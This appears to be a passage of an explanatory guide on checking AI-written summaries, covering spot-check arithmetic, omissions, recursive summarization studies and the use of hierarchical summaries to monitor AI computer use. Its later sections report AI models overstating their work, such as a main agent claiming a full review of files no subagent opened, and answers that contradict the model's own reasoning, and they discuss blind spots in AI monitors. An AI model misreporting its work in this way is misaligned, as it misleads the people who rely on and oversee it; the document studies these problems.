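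| Claims checked at random | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 13 | 89% | 41% |
| 14 | 92% | 48% |
| 19 | 100% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of two false claims among 20, a reviewer has to check 14. If only one claim is false, the reviewer has to check 18. Spot-checks can therefore expose a summary with many errors, but they are poor at finding the last one. A reviewer who finds one false claim should check the rest or go back to the source, because the other false claim is usually among those not yet checked.

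Checking the riskiest claims can work much better than checking claims at random. Suppose 8 of the 20 claims contain a number, a date or a condition, and the reviewer checks 5 of those 8. If both false claims are among the eight, the chance of finding at least one rises from 45% to 89%, and a sixth check raises it to 96%. If only one is among them, the chance with five checks is 63%. If neither is, the chance is zero, so a reviewer with a poor sense of where the errors are would do better to choose at random. Claims without a link are an obvious place to start, as are the last claims of a long summary, where Yang and colleagues found the weakest support.

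People also miss errors in the claims they check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the matching paragraphs caught about 80% of the wrong answers. At that rate, checking five random claims gives a 37% chance of catching a false one, and a 90% chance takes 17 checks.

Links change this calculation mainly by making it practical to check every claim. At the speed with matching paragraphs, 33 seconds per claim, checking all 20 claims would take 11 minutes. That is less than the 15 minutes of checking in the break-even example, although contract passages would probably take longer to read than popular-science ones.

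### Passages the summary does not cover

A reviewer who checks all 20 claims can still approve a bad contract, because citations link only from claims in the summary. An omission, which is already harder to find than a misstatement, has no link to check. The manager's original half-page summary omits the renewal clause but could still have perfect citation precision and recall, because both measures cover only what is in the summary.

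Another measure is how much of the source's content a summary includes. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that the conclusions of the medical search tool OpenEvidence covered 51.7% of the facts in the corresponding published reviews. The tool had to find its own evidence, so it may not have retrieved the sources for some of the missing facts.

Very precise links can hide an omission that looser ones would reveal. In the boiler report, the technician "fitted a new valve from the same batch and tested it once". If the summary says only that the technician fitted and tested a new valve, a link to the whole sentence shows the safety officer that the valve came from the same batch, while a link to only the matching words leaves that out. The short citations that halved checking time therefore have a drawback that the timing experiments did not measure. Irons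 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people worked faster from excerpts than from full texts but missed more of the key information.

One possible remedy for omissions is to mark the parts of the source that the summary covers. In *Traceable Text*, a reader who holds down a key sees every source passage linked to a claim, and unmarked passages are missing from the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues hid these marks by default to avoid overwhelming readers, and they did not test whether the marks help people find omissions.

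Coverage marking suits short sources. The medical notes had about 300 words and the summaries about 150, so a reader could look over the unmarked text in under a minute. If the manager's half page made ten claims, each linked to a 60-word passage, the marks would cover 600 of the contract's 24,000 words, leaving 97.5% of the contract to look over.

For a long source, the interface could list the headings of the clauses that no claim links to. If the contract had 60 clauses and the summary drew on 8, the other 52 headings would take about a minute to read, and a heading such as "Automatic renewal" would stand out. But the renewal sentence might sit in a clause headed "Term", which the summary already cites for the three-year term, so the list would omit it. The same problem occurs within a sentence in the boiler report, where a link to the valve sentence marks the batch as covered although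 the summary leaves out the batch.

*TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for reading scientific papers, shows a short summary of every section and paragraph in its original place, with a link to the text behind each point. No section is left out, but a paragraph's summary can still omit a detail, and the result is longer than a half-page summary.

An AI system could also rank the unmarked passages by importance, as Lin and colleagues' model does for hospital records. That model learned from past summaries, so it would probably give a low rank to the kind of fact that clinicians have seldom had reason to mention.

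## Summaries of summaries

When a source is too long to summarize in one go, or there are many sources, an AI system can summarize the parts and then summarize those summaries. A citation in the final text may then lead only to another summary. Recursive summarization repeats the process until one text remains:

1. Split the source into parts that are short enough to summarize.
2. Summarize each part.
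3. Join the summaries in order.
4. If the joined text is still too long, treat it as a new source and return to step 1. Otherwise, summarize it one last time.

When an AI system summarizes its own summaries, only the first round works from the original text. A purchasing manager with 200 supply contracts might have the system write half a page on each, then one page on every ten contracts, then one page on all 200. If the half page on contract 17 omits its renewal clause, the later rounds can't restore it.

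### Rating summaries of unread books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) to supervise AI on work that takes people too long to judge. Training on people's ratings requires raters who can judge the outputs, and they can't tell which of two summaries of a novel is better without knowing the novel. The raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks that replaced this work. They had enough time for about 100,000 small tasks, but could have covered at most 2,000 whole books in the same time.

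The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so an average book was split into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each. The model summarized each passage, then merged 10 to 13 summaries at a time, and usually needed two more rounds of merging to reach a single summary. For context, it also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book. At every level, labelers wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers trained the model on the results. A labeler judging a summary of several chapters read only the summaries one level down.

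To test the whole-book summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time, but on average they were significantly worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step, because errors from every step end up in the final text.

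The labelers could not have caught many of these errors during training because they judged each summary only against its direct input. If a passage summary got an event wrong, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the book when the lower summaries were contradictory or confusing, but this would have complicated the task and the software. Labelers would also still have missed false claims that fit the rest of the story.

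One such claim comes from a model's summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. Somebody asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter and summarized this as a request for "her hand in marriage". A marriage proposal matters far more to a novel's plot than a dance, so a later round of summarizing would probably be more likely to keep the mistaken proposal.

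### The arithmetic of repeated compression

At tenfold compression, three rounds turn 100,000 words into 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. If a fact survives each round with probability 0.9, it survives all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. In general:

rounds needed = log(source length / final length) / log(compression per round)

chance that a fact survives = (chance of surviving one round)^rounds

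A probability as high as 0.9 makes sense only for facts that a good summarizer would want to keep. Most of a book's facts should disappear in the first round of summarizing.

| Chance of surviving one round | Three rounds | Five rounds | 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.004 |

Getting from 100,000 words to 100 takes three rounds of tenfold compression or five rounds of fivefold compression. If each tenfold round has a 0.9 probability of keeping a fact, the five gentler rounds are more likely to preserve it only if each keeps it with a probability above 0.94.

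The loss can still be worth accepting. At the average reading speed, 100,000 words take seven hours, worth $700 at $100 an hour. Suppose 2% of such sources have a serious flaw, and a single fact reveals it to anyone who sees that fact. Reading only the final 100 words then raises the chance of missing a flaw by 27 percentage points, but saves money if a miss costs less than about $129,000. If one round could produce the 100 words and keep the fact with probability 0.9, the threshold would be $350,000.

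### Where the arithmetic fails

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the rounds are independent. But Wu and colleagues used one model at every level, and a model that treats renewal terms as minor in the first round will probably do so in the second. If half of the important facts always survive and the other half survive each round with probability 0.8, the first-round average is still 0.9. After three rounds, 76% of the facts survive, slightly more than the 73% expected if rounds were independent, but the lost facts are all of the same kind in every contract.

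This also makes a second attempt less useful. If every fact had the same 27% chance of being omitted, two independent summaries would both omit a given fact only 7% of the time. In the half-and-half example, the figure is 12%, and a fact that the model consistently treats as unimportant would be missing both times. A second attempt can still help, because Wu and colleagues got noticeably different summaries when they split the same book at different points.

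Poor summaries at one level can also cause new errors at the next. Labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Extra training on the lowest level generally improved the ratings one level up.

Invented content doesn't fit the model, because it was never in the source. If each of 200 passage summaries has a 1% chance of containing an invented event, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. A later round may happen to drop the event, but its input usually contains no evidence that would reveal the mistake.

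Minor details can also reach the final summary because they dominated one passage. One of the OpenAI models, trained only on labelers' sample summaries, summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. In the best-rated of its nine attempts, two of the eight sentences are about a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, and none mentions that Obama won an election.

Faint signals spread over many parts of a text are the hardest to preserve in summaries of summaries. Wu and colleagues describe small details that together show growing love or resentment between characters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, although the feeling may be a main theme of the book. They also mention mystery stories, where a detail becomes important only later.

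Suppose that, in one night, forty agents each report that a login to the same server failed once before it worked. A good summary of any one report would leave this out. Forty failures could be a sign of an attack, but a summary written from the forty summaries couldn't mention them. Each of the forty summaries is accurate, so asking for more accuracy wouldn't fix this. Requiring every summary to record the number of failed logins would let the next summarizer add them up, but somebody has to think of that beforehand.

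### Putting source passages back

One way to limit these losses is to reintroduce source text at each merge. Ou and Lapata (2025) argue in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that merging can amplify invented content, and they tested several ways to prevent this. They used 151 sets of US court documents and 194 books, averaging over 130,000 tokens each. Llama 3.1 models summarized the sources in 8,000-token parts and then merged the summaries.

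They tried three ways to choose passages:

- Extract uses a separate model, trained to pick out a text's key sentences.
- Retrieve searches the part for passages that resemble its summary.
- Cite has the summarizing model cite passages as it writes, and keeps the ones it cites most.

The passages then either replaced the summaries in the next merge or accompanied them as supporting evidence. For both kinds of source, some version with passages beat both ordinary merging and summarizing the source once, after cutting it to fit the model, on almost every automatic measure. Using extracted passages alongside the summaries did best most often, and citing did worst.

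For books, replacing the intermediate summaries with passages from the source added about 10 points to one measure of how well the source supports the final summary, using the smaller model. That measure compares the final summary with the source, so it should favour one made directly from the source's words. It is a weaker test of whether the summary covers what matters, and Ou and Lapata conclude that the written summaries are still needed for completeness.

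How the passages are chosen determines which errors they can fix. Retrieve looks for text similar to the summary, so it can help correct a claim but is unlikely to find what the summary left out. Extract picks sentences without looking at the summary and may recover an omitted fact, which could be one reason it did better. With both methods, later rounds choose only from passages that earlier rounds kept, so a clause missed in the first round is still lost.

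### Running summaries

An agent that works for a long time often keeps a running summary. After each new piece of text, it rewrites the summary to include the new material and discards the original text. A fact from the beginning must survive every later rewrite. If each fact had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, only about 7% of the earliest facts would remain after 25 rewrites.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated summarization on 338 scientific papers. A model read each paper in up to 25 pieces of 500 tokens, updating a summary of at most 500 tokens after each piece. Another model then answered five multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a third of a point, and "insufficient information" scored zero. A separate test asked about details that appeared only in the third to seventh pieces,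 which had to remain in the summary through 13 to 22 further updates.

MaxIM is a training method that rewards the summarizer at every update for keeping information that will matter later and for staying close to what it has just read. The table compares a model trained this way with one that only received instructions and one trained to imitate good sample summaries.

| | Instructions only | Trained on samples | MaxIM |
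|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions | 31% | 39% | 66% |
| Score on early details | 17% | 12% | 49% |
| Claims in the summary that the paper supports | 98% | 75% | 97% |
| Supported claims per summary | 33 | 21 | 54 |

Errors compounded in the model trained on samples. After 25 updates, a quarter of its claims lacked support and 12% contradicted the paper. Nearly everything in the summaries from the model given only instructions was true, but they lacked the information needed to answer 68% of the questions.

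Much of the loss comes from the length limit. With 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the model given only instructions scored 64%, almost as high as MaxIM with 500. If the reader has time, a longer summary is an easier fix than a new training method.

Jeong and colleagues also tested conversations with simulated users, in which the assistant saw only the latest exchange and a running summary of the user's goals and preferences. When the assistant had no summary, an AI judge rated user satisfaction at 8.58 out of 10. Summaries from a model rewarded only for the accuracy of the final summary lowered this by 0.30 points, although their final versions were nearly as accurate as MaxIM's. The drop probably came from errors in earlier versions, which led the assistant to act on false assumptions. MaxIM's summaries raised satisfaction by only 0.05 points. Running summaries add little to short conversations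 and can easily make them worse.

### Whether longer context windows remove the levels

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window was too small for a book, so books had to be summarized in levels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's holds a million tokens, enough for several novels. A model that can read a whole chapter at once is less likely to mistake a dance for a proposal, and one that can read a whole book can in principle notice a signal spread across it.

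*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 102 questions. Each question required information from every document in a set of financial reports or academic papers. The sets averaged 11 documents and came to 200,000–250,000 tokens. GPT-5 graded the answers out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68.0 when it received all the documents at once. When a separate subagent searched each document and Gemini 2.5 Pro merged the findings, the average was 58.1, at 38% of the cost.

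The ten-point gap may have arisen before merging. The subagents ran on a cheaper model and could make at most five searches each, so they may have missed facts. The findings always fit into one merge, so the test doesn't show how much a second level of merging would lower the score. Still, a reviewer with one long contract has good reason to let a model read it whole. The score of 68 shows that even a model with everything in view can give an incomplete answer.

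Even with larger context windows, a system still has to summarize a million records in levels. If each record had 20,000 tokens, the records would fill 20,000 windows of a million tokens each. Summaries of 200 tokens each would still fill 200 windows, so the system would need at least one more round of summarizing before it could produce a single report.

A model's ability to process longer texts doesn't increase how much a person can read. A model that turns 100,000 words into 100 in one step avoids errors that compound across steps, but it leaves out almost everything and gives the reader nothing between the summary and the source. Summarizing in levels produces intermediate texts that a person can read. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who finds an isolated fact in a book summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage.

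*TreeReader*, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, summarizes a paper's paragraphs first and then builds each section's summary from the summaries below it, partly because models overlook details in long inputs. Its developers report that it made skimming and searching papers more efficient than a PDF reader did, but they tested it with only five researchers.

### Monitoring AI use through summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Some misuse of this feature is visible only across many requests. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic uses two levels of summaries to look for such patterns.

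A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Each summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A model then combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report that describes the types of use, assesses possible harm and cites representative interactions. The report also includes a harm level, which determines whether a person reviews it. The fixed structure can preserve weak signals, because every summary records the purpose of the request even when a single click looks trivial. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed such attempts.

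Anthropic staff compared first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Summaries with minor deficiencies could still pass. If 2% fail on completeness, a report that combines 300 summaries would include about six with more serious gaps.

Reports on a user's overall behaviour are harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues had reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to possible misuse, open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the citations lead only to interactions the model selected. The study found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure tests mainly for false alarms. When a report wrongly made a user look harmless, reviewers had no reason to open the originals.

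An outside test found some benefit from the same approach. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI monitors on agents carrying out 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or covertly copying files for theft. Monitors that judged the agent's actions and reasoning step by step detected 77% of the tasks on average. Hierarchical summaries improved detection by up to 13%. For a monitor that caught 40 of the 52 tasks, that is up to five more if the 13% is a relative gain, or up to seven if it is percentage points.

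The gain may come from judging the whole run together, since copying a folder of pictures looks innocent until a later step shows its purpose. Most of the agents' runs took no more than ten steps, so the test provides little evidence about runs with hundreds. The detection rate covers only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, and the rate can't show whether summaries also led to more false alarms.

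Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a much larger use, in which the company applied recursive summarization to more than a million transcripts from the model's training. It found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, but a full human review was impractical because reading a million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 80 working years. The method is well suited to finding overconfidence, which is visible within a single transcript and can be recorded in a first-level summary. It would more easily miss misbehaviour that becomes apparent only when someone compares transcripts.

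### Claims passed up from subagents

An agent that delegates work to subagents also writes a summary of summaries when it reports to the user. In this case, the subagents are summarizing their own work. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, and OverclaimBench showed that a main agent can report a full review even when there are files no subagent opened.

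If the manager's agent divides the 200 contracts among 20 subagents, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting that it read all ten of its contracts, the chance that at least one report is false is 64%. The main agent's statement "All 200 contracts reviewed" is true only if all 20 reports are true, so it is much less reliable than any single report.

Putting a main agent in charge seems to limit errors. Akay and colleagues cite an evaluation of 180 multi-agent setups by Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested explanations. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. But a coordinator that reads only the subagents' reports can catch little besides contradictions between them.

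Claims that something is absent are the hardest to pass on safely. The subagents in *SPD-RAG* were told to run at least two searches before concluding that a document lacked a piece of information. Two failed searches reasonably support "not found", but a merged report can easily change that to "does not exist". The manager can check a quoted renewal clause in seconds, but a subagent that finds no such clause has nothing to quote.

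Suppose the final report lists 31 contracts that renew automatically and 169 that don't, but four of the 169 actually do. Checking the 31 against their quoted clauses would reveal none of these errors. A manager who opened 20 of the other 169 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.
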